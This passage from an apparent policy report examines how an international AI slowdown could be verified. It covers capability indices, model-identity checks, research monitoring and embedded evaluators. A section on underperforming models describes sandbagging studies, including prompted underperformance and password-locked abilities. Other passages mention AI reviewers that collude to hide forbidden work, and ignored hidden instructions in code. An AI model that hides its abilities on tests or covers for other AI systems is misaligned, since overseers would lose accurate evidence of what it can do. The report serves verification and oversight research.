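where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and *α* how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A program estimates all three from the published results. The table applies the formula to two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML consists of unusual machine-learning tasks and ARC-AGI of visual puzzles.

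| Model's ECI | WeirdML (*α* = 0.08) | ARC-AGI (*α* = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 160 | 76% | 96% |
| 170 | 88% | 99% |

Epoch AI fixes the scale of its index by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) a score of 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) 150. The size of a point therefore depends on the statistical model. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a forum post about the vertical axes of AI graphs, compares the index to IQ. A rise from 130 to 140 is not necessarily as big an advance as a rise from 160 to 170.

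Scores also change after publication, because Epoch AI recalculates them as new results come in. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave OpenAI's model a score of 166, which had risen to 169 by November. A treaty that limited progress to a set number of points a year would have to fix the benchmarks and the formula in advance.

### How long a slowdown takes to show

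Since September 2024 the highest score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 a year for non-reasoning models. Thirteen models set records between September 2024 and June 2026, one about every seven and a half weeks. The last, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5. In autumn GPT-6 Astra reached 169 and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174. The trend line for mid-November was 168, and Fable 5.2 was at the very top of Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for a new record, 164.5 to 174.1.

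Suppose an agreement halves the pace from 14 points a year to 7. After six months, the best model is 0.5 × (14 − 7) = 3.5 points below where it would have been. This gap is smaller than the five-point step from GPT-6 Astra to Fable 5.2, so one large release could hide the slowdown. The gap is also about as large as the uncertainty in a single score, since the 90 per cent interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8.

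Epoch AI's range, which extends about 3.5 points below the trend line and 6 above, gives a rough idea of how long it would take to confirm a slowdown. If progress slowed to half the pace, the new trend would reach the bottom of the old range after six months, but about half of the new records would still fall inside it. If records vary as much around the slower trend, 95 per cent of new records will fall below the old range only when the two trends are 3.5 + 6 = 9.5 points apart. The gap grows by 7 points a year, so that would take about 16 months. Using several records together would shorten the wait, but probably not to a few weeks.

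A gap between record scores is weak evidence by itself that developers are complying with an agreed slowdown. After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, no model beat its score for almost a year, even though developers had not agreed to slow down.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes a way to detect sudden accelerations by looking for a single date when the trend changes, though Epoch AI acknowledges that real changes may be more gradual. A treaty would make the search easier because the verifier would know when the slowdown was supposed to begin. But if American companies are only six to twelve months ahead of China, 16 months is too long to wait for a warning. The index is more useful for checking each year whether an agreement is working.

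### Models that are too good for their declared compute

Epoch AI does not use training compute to calculate the index, so a verifier can compare a model's score with its training compute. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B and GPT-5 within two days of each other. GPT-5 used about 13 times as much compute and scored 150, while gpt-oss-120B scored 140.7. In this one comparison, a tenfold increase in compute corresponded to about 8 points. DeepSeek-R1, which used slightly less compute than gpt-oss-120B, scored 139.7. If a developer had declared that much compute for a model that scored 150, a verifier would have had reason to ask for an explanation.

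A surprisingly high score could also come from more efficient training. On the same conversion, efficiency gains of 1.9-fold to threefold a year add 2 to 4 points a year at constant compute. The fiftyfold gain that Magic reported would add about 14 points at once, so an honest company with such a method would look as though it had hidden 98 per cent of its training compute. The comparison also needs compute figures for many models, and these are scarce for recent models with secret weights, according to a comment under Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. A surprisingly high score is therefore a good reason to inspect the training records, but it is too weak to support an accusation by itself.

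Distillation complicates the comparison further, because it can raise a follower's score by many points with little computing of its own. Scores can rise quickly without an obvious new training run. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 149.2 in April 2026, and an updated version scored 155.2 sixteen weeks later. The unchanged version number suggests that DeepSeek improved the model after pre-training, but the index does not show whether it used distillation, reinforcement learning or something else.

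A Chinese company that distilled an American model could make the US government suspect a secret training run, and a company with a secret run could pass it off as distillation. To tell the two apart, inspectors would need the suspected company's training data. They could also check the American developer's records for accounts that requested enough text to distill its model. Distillation can also help a slowdown. A company that depends on it will slow down when the leading developer does, because it will have no better model to copy.

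### Releases lag behind what companies have

Public indices cover only models that outsiders can use. When Anthropic began selling Fable 5.2 in November, it reserved Mythos, a counterpart without the same safeguards, for vetted groups (Linford, *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*, 2026). Days earlier, a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model had proved an 18-year-old conjecture about quantum computing (Linford, *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, 2026).

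Governments influence release dates too. The US government restricted access to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. A late release may therefore reflect a government decision rather than slower research.

A company could appear to slow down by delaying its releases. At 14 points a year, three months of progress is 3.5 points. If a company released its models promptly when an agreement began but three months late half a year later, its public scores would show the same halving as in the earlier example, even though its research had continued at full speed. Conversely, a company that had slowed down could look as though it hadn't if it released a stock of models it had finished earlier. Detecting either case requires testing models inside the company and knowing when it finished them.

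### Saturated benchmarks and unequal test conditions

Once a model solves nearly every problem in a benchmark, further progress hardly changes its score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores of 98 per cent on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and 100 per cent on ExploitBench. Epoch AI includes a model in its index only if at least four of its scores are between 10 and 90 per cent, so the index can keep covering new models only if people keep writing harder problems.

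Harder problems are also harder to write correctly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that an audit fixed errors in 42 per cent of FrontierMath's problems, after which scores rose across the board. A verifier who compared scores from before and after the audit would have mistaken the corrections for progress in AI. Companies have many private benchmarks that could help. *Epoch AI*, an online note about the organisation, says Anthropic runs its own version of the index with hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal, but its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

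A single number can also hide progress in the skills that matter most. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where it trailed Anthropic's Fable 5.1. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore replaces the single scale with separate scales for four kinds of skill. High scores also do not guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of an employee. A treaty to slow automated AI research would need tests of AI research in particular.

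Results also depend on how much the tester spends. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 came first in an index run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, but took 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. It produced almost four times as many tokens as the median competing system. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* adds that cost varies enormously with the reasoning effort and with the software that connects the model to its tools. A treaty would have to specify both, and inspectors should test at several levels of spending. A company with 100,000 chips can always spend more on a problem than its inspectors did, so the inspectors' result is a lower estimate of what the company could achieve.

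### Confirming that the tested model is the one in use

A company could submit a weaker model for the test and keep using a better one. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart describe how a verifier could detect this using the confidential computing features of AI chips. During the test, the chip signs a hash of the model's weights and the software running them, and the chips that serve customers do the same. If the hashes match, the test chip and the customer-serving chips are running the same model. To connect that model to a declared training run, the verifier can repeat part of the training, as in Shavit's scheme.

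The same equipment can show that the test went as stated. In the procedure the United Nations brief describes, both sides first review the test program, then the developer supplies the model and the evaluator supplies the questions. Neither learns anything about the other's contribution except the final results, so the developer cannot train its next model on the questions. This protection is probably not secure against every state, and in November 2024, when Scher and Thiergart were writing, Nvidia's version worked on only one H100 at a time. They expected a usable proof that two models are the same to take one to four years to develop.

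Requiring hashes to match would also be too strict, because developers often adjust a model between the outside test and its release. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a tamper-proof log of every change, which a verifier could use to confirm that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one. The treaty could set a limit on the difference.

A cheaper check is to repeat the test through the service that customers use. Suppose the submitted model solves 72 per cent of 1,000 problems and the public model solves 80 per cent of another 1,000 of equal difficulty. Chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 4 percentage points. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, the 8-point difference would mean the public model was about two ECI points better.

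Safeguards can distort such a comparison. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, safeguards sent about 8 per cent of the tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. If the older model failed tasks that Fable 5 would have solved, the score could fall by up to 8 points, as much as in the example. In a blog post on Fable 5, Osmani complains that its safeguard against distillation can also restrict users without notice. Inspectors would need a way to switch off these safeguards, or at least to see when they took effect.

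If nobody trusts the chips, inspectors could sit beside the company's staff during the test, or repeat part of it in a jointly trusted data centre. Neither method would reveal a stronger model that the company never mentioned. Scher and Thiergart expect intelligence agencies to notice some such models from their economic or military effects, but consider them hard to detect when they are used for cyber operations or for AI development, which is the main concern of a slowdown agreement.

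### Models that underperform

Even a test of the right model can give a false result if the model does worse than it could. Companies now advertise high scores, so today's results are weak evidence of how accurate scores would be under a limit on capabilities.

Researchers have produced this behaviour deliberately. In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while still answering harmless questions well. The same year, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good examples often restored the ability completely. This is encouraging for inspectors who are allowed to retrain a model, but these models hid the ability only because they had been trained to. A more capable model might underperform strategically without such training, and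 Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to prove that tests have shown the full ability of a sufficiently advanced system.

Inspectors could also compare test results with everyday use. If a company's engineers use a model for most of their programming but it fails ordinary programming tests, either the tests are flawed or the model is not using its full ability on them. MIRI said in March 2026 that capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them, and it hoped a slowdown would let evaluators catch up.

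### Downloadable models and tests during training

How much an outsider can check depends largely on whether the company publishes the weights.

| | Downloadable model | Model available only as a service |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Anyone can hash the file | The company can change the model or reroute requests |
| Hidden ability | Testers can retrain the model to look for it | Testers can retrain it only if the company lets them |
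| Tools and spending | Testers choose them | The company sets some of the limits |
| Training compute | Size is visible, but the amount of training usually is not | Testers depend on the company's figures |
| If tests find a danger | Nobody can recall the copies | The company can withdraw the model |

Several leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, while the best American models are available only as services. American inspectors could therefore test many Chinese models without asking permission, but Chinese inspectors would need American companies to cooperate. A treaty that relied on published weights would give Chinese companies a reason to stop publishing their best models, which would end the American advantage.

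Outside organizations already test some models before release, as Epoch AI and METR did with Claude Mythos Preview. Such tests suit a rule about what the public may use, but they come too late for a rule about AI research, because a company can start using a model for research as soon as the model works.

To measure a model's capabilities before release, inspectors would have to test saved copies of its weights during training. At a rate of 14 points a year, monthly tests would find an average gain of a little over one point. The tests would cost little, since running 1,000 tasks at Fable 5.2's price comes to about $27,000. However, a model fresh from pre-training shows little of what it will later be able to do, as the gain from GPT-4o to o3 showed. Inspectors would therefore have to give each saved copy a standard course of post-training before testing it, and test the company's own version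 again after every major training stage. A company with a better post-training method could still achieve higher performance with the same model than the inspectors did.

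## Monitoring research

If models keep improving while their training compute stays at the cap, someone has found better algorithms or data. Tests reveal this only after the research has succeeded, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict the research. They warn that steady gains in efficiency could eventually make home computers powerful enough to be dangerous, and that some discoveries make efficiency jump suddenly. The transformer, the network design behind all current frontier models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, according to an estimate they cite. That is nearly two years of progress at the threefold annual rate they assume. A different approach to AI might need so little compute that a cap would hardly affect it.

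Their draft agreement would restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose models, training methods that evade monitoring, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. An office staffed by the member states would label each restricted activity either "controlled", meaning people could do it under supervision, or "banned", meaning nobody could do, fund, teach or publish it. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general capabilities.

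### Papers, patents, staff and silence

Research leaves fewer physical traces than a data centre, but researchers write things down, hire colleagues and seek credit for their work.

| Trace | What it can indicate | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Which methods a group has mastered | Companies publish late or not at all |
| Patents | Which inventions a company expects to use | Applications stay unpublished for months, and governments can keep some secret |
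| Code | Exactly which method someone built | A group can keep a second, hidden copy |
| Experiment logs | What someone tried, and on how many chips | The group's own software writes them |
| Job advertisements | Which skills a group lacks | Serving customers takes many of the same skills |
| Staff movements | Where experts are gathering | People also move for money or family |
| Sudden silence | Work that has become secret | Commercial secrecy looks the same |

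Nuclear inspectors already use some of these traces. *Technical Publications As Indicators For Nuclear Fuel Cycle Declarable Activities* (2014) describes how IAEA analysts study papers and patents to learn what technology a state has and who works with whom, then compare the results with the state's declarations. Exchange Monitor reports that the analysts extract authors, titles and institutions from the papers and use software to find clusters of links.

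The same method could work for AI because the field has few leading experts. Scher and colleagues counted a total of 2,708 contributors named in the announcements and reports of six leading models. They estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier work. The top AI conferences attract about 70,000 people, which gives an idea of how many others a verifier might have to consider.

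The most famous of these clues is silence, because Flyorov noticed in 1942 that papers on fission had vanished. Physicists had begun the secrecy themselves, and Weart's *Scientists with a secret* recounts how one group tried in the spring of 1939 to restrict knowledge of chain reactions. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how American scientists withheld a paper reporting that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Secrecy therefore hindered Germany but alerted the Soviet Union. Soviet intelligence still had to confirm Flyorov's clue, however, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw Flyorov's letter to him.

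A researcher's silence is weaker evidence of a secret project in AI, because companies keep new methods secret for commercial reasons, as *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out. As an invented example, suppose a verifier follows 5,000 researchers and 500 of them stop publishing each year for ordinary reasons. If a secret project recruits another 50, who also stop publishing that year, only one in eleven of the silent researchers works for it. It would be more suspicious if 20 specialists in the same subject stopped publishing within a few months.

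A government could avoid leaving even that clue by continuing to publish old or unimportant results under its researchers' names. *Combating Nuclear Misinformation and Disinformation* warns that deliberate disinformation can compromise the analysis of scientific literature. A treaty that banned publishing some AI research would also make silence normal, so the clue would lose much of its value.

### How much computing a discovery takes

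Researchers usually need chips to test ideas, and a verifier may be able to find those chips. The main difficulty is that many ideas need very few. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used to pre-train Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each from the paper that introduced it. A limit of eight H100s per developer would still have allowed about half of them. All the experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 could do in a little over a day.

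A quarter of the innovations took almost no training because they only made the same calculations run faster. Some of these still required many chips for testing. For example, the experiments on ZeRO, a method for dividing a model among chips, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

Barnett counted only the experiments reported in each paper, so the figures leave out failed attempts and later tests on larger models. Compute requirements are also growing. If the trends continue to 2028, the typical innovation will use about 1,000 H100s and, if it needs training runs, 10²⁴ FLOP. But researchers use more chips partly because more are available, and they would use fewer under a cap.

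*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that small experiments are not enough. It compares transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a fairly high level of error, and a twenty-ninth to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 352.

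A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text cut the compute needed by another factor of 3.7 at that scale. Measured logarithmically, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. An earlier version of the rule, published in 2020, was worse partly because it was based on studies of small models.

The largest model in the study's experiments had 29 million parameters, so the big savings are extrapolations. The study also does not cover reinforcement learning or anything after 2023. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were building larger models. Under a cap, they might look for methods that work well at small scale.

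Some larger tests can also be run without a visible site. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could complete a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in a little over three weeks, though a frontier run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take the same cluster about 300 years. A verifier is therefore unlikely to catch most small discoveries, but can make it hard for a secret group to learn which of them work at frontier scale.

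### Scher's 28 mechanisms

Scher's catalogue of June 2026 contains 28 ways to check or support limits on research, grouped by what they target.

| Target | Number | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | Someone has to find a lead |
| Declared organisations | 12 | AI code review, resident auditors, registration of plans, monitoring software on work devices | Staff can work elsewhere |
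| Declared chips | 5 | Reviews of training runs, training data and inference | Undeclared chips |
| Spread of dangerous knowledge and models | 3 | Secrecy about algorithms, limits on models that can do AI research | Delays a secret project without revealing it |

Five of the 28, such as teaching researchers the rules, are not verification in the usual sense. Others would provide only weak evidence. American intelligence agencies give their staff lie-detector tests, but scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. An organisation could also have five or more employees from different divisions sign a statement that no restricted research is under way. This would cost little, and an organisation that cheated would have to persuade more people to lie, but Scher expects it to fail against a highly competent adversary. International search warrants would be stronger.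 The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to demand short-notice inspections anywhere in another member state, though none has used it.

Interviews and signed statements could start soon, but for declared organisations Scher favours automated checks that involve human inspectors only when something looks wrong.

**AI-assisted code review.** The company would send all its production and research code to an AI reviewer, perhaps with its experiment logs and research documents. The reviewer would report only possible violations, such as a file that contains a new training algorithm, so inspectors would not have to read the company's code. Inspectors would also need to confirm that the code the company ran was the code it submitted, which they could do by comparing hashes.

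Anthropic has Claude review every proposed change to its code for bugs and security flaws. In a retrospective test, this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. If a reviewer recognised forbidden research equally often, and a project needed ten separate changes to the code, the chance of at least one flag would be 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or 98 per cent. But nobody had disguised those bugs, and a cheat with a copy of the reviewer could try disguises until one worked, then use it for all ten changes.

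The reviewer must also resist hidden instructions in the code and must not help another AI system conceal its work. False alarms would also burden inspectors. At a company that makes 10,000 changes a week, a 1 per cent false alarm rate would give them 100 innocent changes to examine each week. Anthropic says human review has already become a bottleneck.

**Registration of research plans.** Before starting a project, researchers would describe its aim, methods and the chips they expected to use. The authority would decide whether the work was free, controlled or banned, probably with the help of an automated classifier. Inspectors could later compare the plans with the jobs run on the organisation's chips. Scher thinks that registration would mainly prevent accidental violations, but it would also leave deliberate violators without an excuse. If forbidden work went ahead, either the authority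 would have misjudged the plan or someone would have evaded registration.

Nobody can reliably predict where research will lead. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation, which a reviewer might well have approved as a harmless application. Registration would also reveal a company's best ideas to officials from a rival state. An automated classifier in a sealed facility would reduce that risk, but officials would still have to read the disputed plans.

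**Review of experiments on declared chips.** For each training run above an agreed size, the owner would submit the code, and a reviewer would compare its methods with a list of known ones. An unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done restricted research, perhaps at a hidden site. Scher considers this check especially valuable because it would stop a secret project from using large declared data centres to apply its discoveries.

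Random sampling works less well for the small experiments that lead to discoveries. An experiment of 10²¹ FLOP would occupy a data centre with 100,000 H100s for only 25 seconds. If a company hid 100 such experiments in a year, inspectors would have to examine about 38,000 randomly chosen chip-hours to have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one that was used for them. That is ten times as many as they would need to detect a hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

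After finding one of these records, someone would still have to understand the code well enough to see that it tested a forbidden idea, because repeating the computation shows only that the record is accurate. Power readings would not show whether the test was forbidden either, unless the treaty banned all training.

### When AI systems do the research

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its own codebase in May. The company also asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

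Claude has also run a whole research project, on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week closing 23 per cent of the gap between the weaker supervisor's performance and what the stronger model could achieve. A team of Claude agents closed 97 per cent, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

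Judgement is harder to measure. Anthropic studied moments when a researcher had chosen poorly and found that Claude's suggested next step was better than the researcher's 64 per cent of the time. When the researcher had chosen well, models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. These figures are from the spring, and Anthropic has released stronger models since.

When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft in 2025, they did not think it was obvious that existing models could do much to advance AI. Anthropic's results make that assumption doubtful. A limit on research now has to cover the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones.

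AI systems that do research are easy to copy and hard to find. If each H100 produces 2,000 tokens a second, as in the earlier gateway example, 16 of them could run 640 copies of a model at 50 tokens a second each, or 320 copies if half the chips run experiments. A very large model would run more slowly. Most of the traces in the earlier table would disappear, because the copies would not apply for jobs, publish papers or talk to inspectors. Scher notes that a secret project today needs both experts and chips, but would need only chips if models were capable enough.

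However, AIs that do research on declared chips are easier to monitor than human researchers. Everything they read and write passes through the owner's computers, so a classifier can examine all of it, whereas nobody can record a person's thoughts. Monitoring AIs this closely also raises fewer legal and moral objections than doing the same to people. Companies already use classifiers to block requests for help with biological weapons, and extending these classifiers to cover AI research would be fairly easy.

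It would be much harder to prove to a foreign inspector that the classifier covers every chip. Users or models could also disguise a forbidden project as permitted work. The privacy problem would remain, because a classifier that reads everything would include customers' conversations.

A treaty could instead let chips run only approved models. The closest precedent Scher gives is the software that restricts copying of films and music, which has a poor record. His examples of rules for new models are a 5 per cent limit on computer code in the training data and a maximum score on tests of AI research. Neither rule would affect models that people have already downloaded, and Scher doubts that companies can protect their secret weights from a determined state. Delaying research limits makes them harder to verify, because the stronger models that spread in the meantime could do more of a secret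 project's work.

### Objections to restricting research

Academic freedom is the most serious legal obstacle in the United States. Mark and Scher conclude that classifying AI research would be a prior restraint, meaning a government ban on speech before publication. Courts presume such bans unconstitutional unless the government shows a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. A paper that made training 10 per cent cheaper would hardly pose such a threat on its own.

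Academic papers on AI probably have the strongest claim to protection under the US Constitution. Commercial research may have a weaker claim, and model weights probably have none, because they instruct a machine and do not communicate ideas to people. In a 1990s case about an encryption algorithm, a federal court ruled that software could be speech, but the case never reached the Supreme Court. A limit on training runs would therefore be easier to defend than a limit on papers.

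Supporters of restrictions reply that the United States already treats nuclear weapon designs as secret from the moment anyone creates them, even in a private company. The Supreme Court has never ruled on that either. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. Scientists have also agreed to limit their own research. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed not to carry out certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. But an AI treaty would have to cover whole areas of a commercial field rather than specific experiments.

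A treaty could not override the American constitution, so the two governments would need to settle this question before signing. Otherwise, American courts might strike down restrictions that China was still expected to enforce.

Unclear definitions make the legal problem worse. The draft would let its research office change what counts as restricted, because a fixed list would soon be out of date. Mark and Scher think that whether a research ban survives in court will depend on how specific it is. Frequent changes would also make it hard for researchers to know what was legal, and some would avoid permitted subjects to be safe. The draft partly addresses these problems by exempting applications and letting researchers ask for a ruling.

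Privacy objections apply most strongly to monitoring software, interviews by foreign officials and the tracking of researchers' jobs. Scher and colleagues argue that these measures would affect relatively few people, and that a researcher's own government could supervise the interviews. Governments could also reward researchers for cooperating. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, helped former Soviet weapons scientists find peaceful work, which gave them a reason to stay in contact.

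Scher acknowledges that governments could use the same powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave as few as one to ten people in charge of it. That comparison will persuade only people who think superintelligence is likely soon, and it does little to protect dissidents whose governments want a reason to search their computers.

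Restrictions could also hold back the safety research that a slowdown is supposed to help. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and which also became a standard way of making chatbots useful. Under the draft, the authority could label such work controlled instead of banned, so that it could continue under supervision. But if each approval took a month, a project that needed six experiments in sequence would spend six months waiting for approvals, half the time gained by a one-year slowdown.

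## Inspectors and evaluators inside AI companies

Whether a training run breaks a rule often depends on its purpose, which power readings and repeated computations do not reveal. An inspector on site can read the plan for each run, see which test results the team used to judge it and ask who wants the finished model.

Inspectors also need to read the post-training data itself, because a file labeled "medical" might consist mostly of general reasoning problems. Similarly, the records of an AI agent, a model that works through long tasks on its own, may show only that it produced ten million tokens. Inspectors could tell whether the agent was helping a customer or running experiments for the company by checking its instructions and where its work ended up.

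People on site can also find work that is missing from the records. Financial auditors pick entries in the accounts and check that the goods exist, but they also pick goods and check that they are in the accounts. Sampling declared jobs is a check of the first kind. For the second, an inspector could choose employees at random, ask what they did last week and look for that work in the logs. If 100 of a company's 2,000 researchers do unrecorded work, interviewing 60 researchers at random gives a 95 per cent chance of reaching at least one of them. The chance falls to 26 per cent if only ten researchers do such work, and any of them who is interviewed may lie.

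### Whole-lab inspection

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that the United States and China could verify a slowdown without any new technology. Each would place inspectors inside the other's leading AI companies, an arrangement the article calls whole-lab inspection.

The inspectors would start with broad physical access to offices and data centres, and read-only access to messages, work logs, code and data on chip use. They would see about as much as the company's head of information security. This access might be quick to set up, because most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of their experiments.

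Inspectors could not read all of these records themselves, so AI agents would search them and pass possible violations to the inspectors. AI Frontiers suggests either the company's own agents or outside ones that the inspectors trust. A company could train its own agents to overlook a forbidden project. Outside agents would be safer for the verifier, but the company would have to let a rival's software read almost all of its records.

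Inspectors would also work beside the staff, question them and examine the equipment. They would start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether these are capabilities research. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s, and its 50 largest jobs take up 80 per cent of the chips' time. The remaining jobs use the equivalent of 20,000 chips, which could reach the draft agreement's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a day and a half. Inspectors would therefore also have to sample the small jobs and add up the compute of all those that contributed to the same model.

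Inspectors' next steps would depend on the rule they were checking. They could watch how much inference the company uses internally, limit how long AI agents work alone and stop the agents from starting training runs. They could test a model before and after post-training and object to its release if it had improved too much. They could also approve only certain kinds of training data, such as data for safety or medicine. But inspectors with read-only access cannot impose such limits, so a government would have to act on their reports.

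According to AI Frontiers, placing inspectors and evaluators inside AI companies could support many years of delay while better technology is developed. It is probably the quickest way to start checking compliance with detailed limits on research. Its effectiveness is untested, and the closest trials are voluntary arrangements between American companies and outside evaluators.

### Who the embedded evaluators are

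In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to the company. They are meant to check that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its models and how it trains them. Amodei considers admitting them the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

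Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator on 18 September. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can watch models being developed, follow release decisions and talk directly to employees. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

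Six METR employees followed in October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports that Anthropic cannot veto their publications but can demand redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal what was redacted.

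METR is funded by donations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. The table compares these arrangements with two older forms of inspection.

| Evaluators | Who chooses them | Who pays | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | METR's reports, after redactions |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | No agreed standard |
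| Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants | The regulator | Plant owners, through fees the regulator sets | Regular inspection reports |
| IAEA inspectors | The IAEA, though a state can refuse individuals | Member states | Mostly summaries |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture does not appear to meet that standard.

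*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not independent either. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. He also says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. This last defect is the most serious for a slowdown, because a company could remove its evaluators just before breaking a rule, although their removal would at least serve as a warning.

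### Other companies and the White House accord

Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News. Google, Meta and OpenAI have experience with less extensive access from a pilot study they joined with Anthropic. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the study, which examined the risks from AI agents that companies use internally.

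*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the White House accord calls for. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and have an internal team check that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls. Finally, an independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

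These terms create no new legal requirements. The auditor would also check whether a company's controls work, so a company with excellent controls could pass however fast it advanced. In November Amodei proposed making embedded evaluators part of federal legislation, alongside speed limits that the evaluators could check.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. Apollo, which tests models for deception, wants developers to make specific safety claims that evaluators can verify or disprove. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) replies, in effect, that it is too early for audits, because companies do not yet make standard safety claims and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control.

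A promise not to use a new model for AI research for 60 days avoids some of this difficulty, because an evaluator could check compliance without first working out how to measure alignment.

### What METR learned from access

METR assessed Anthropic several times in 2026 with different amounts of access, so the results can be compared. In May, it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 carried a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research. After seeing some unpublished material, METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the claim.

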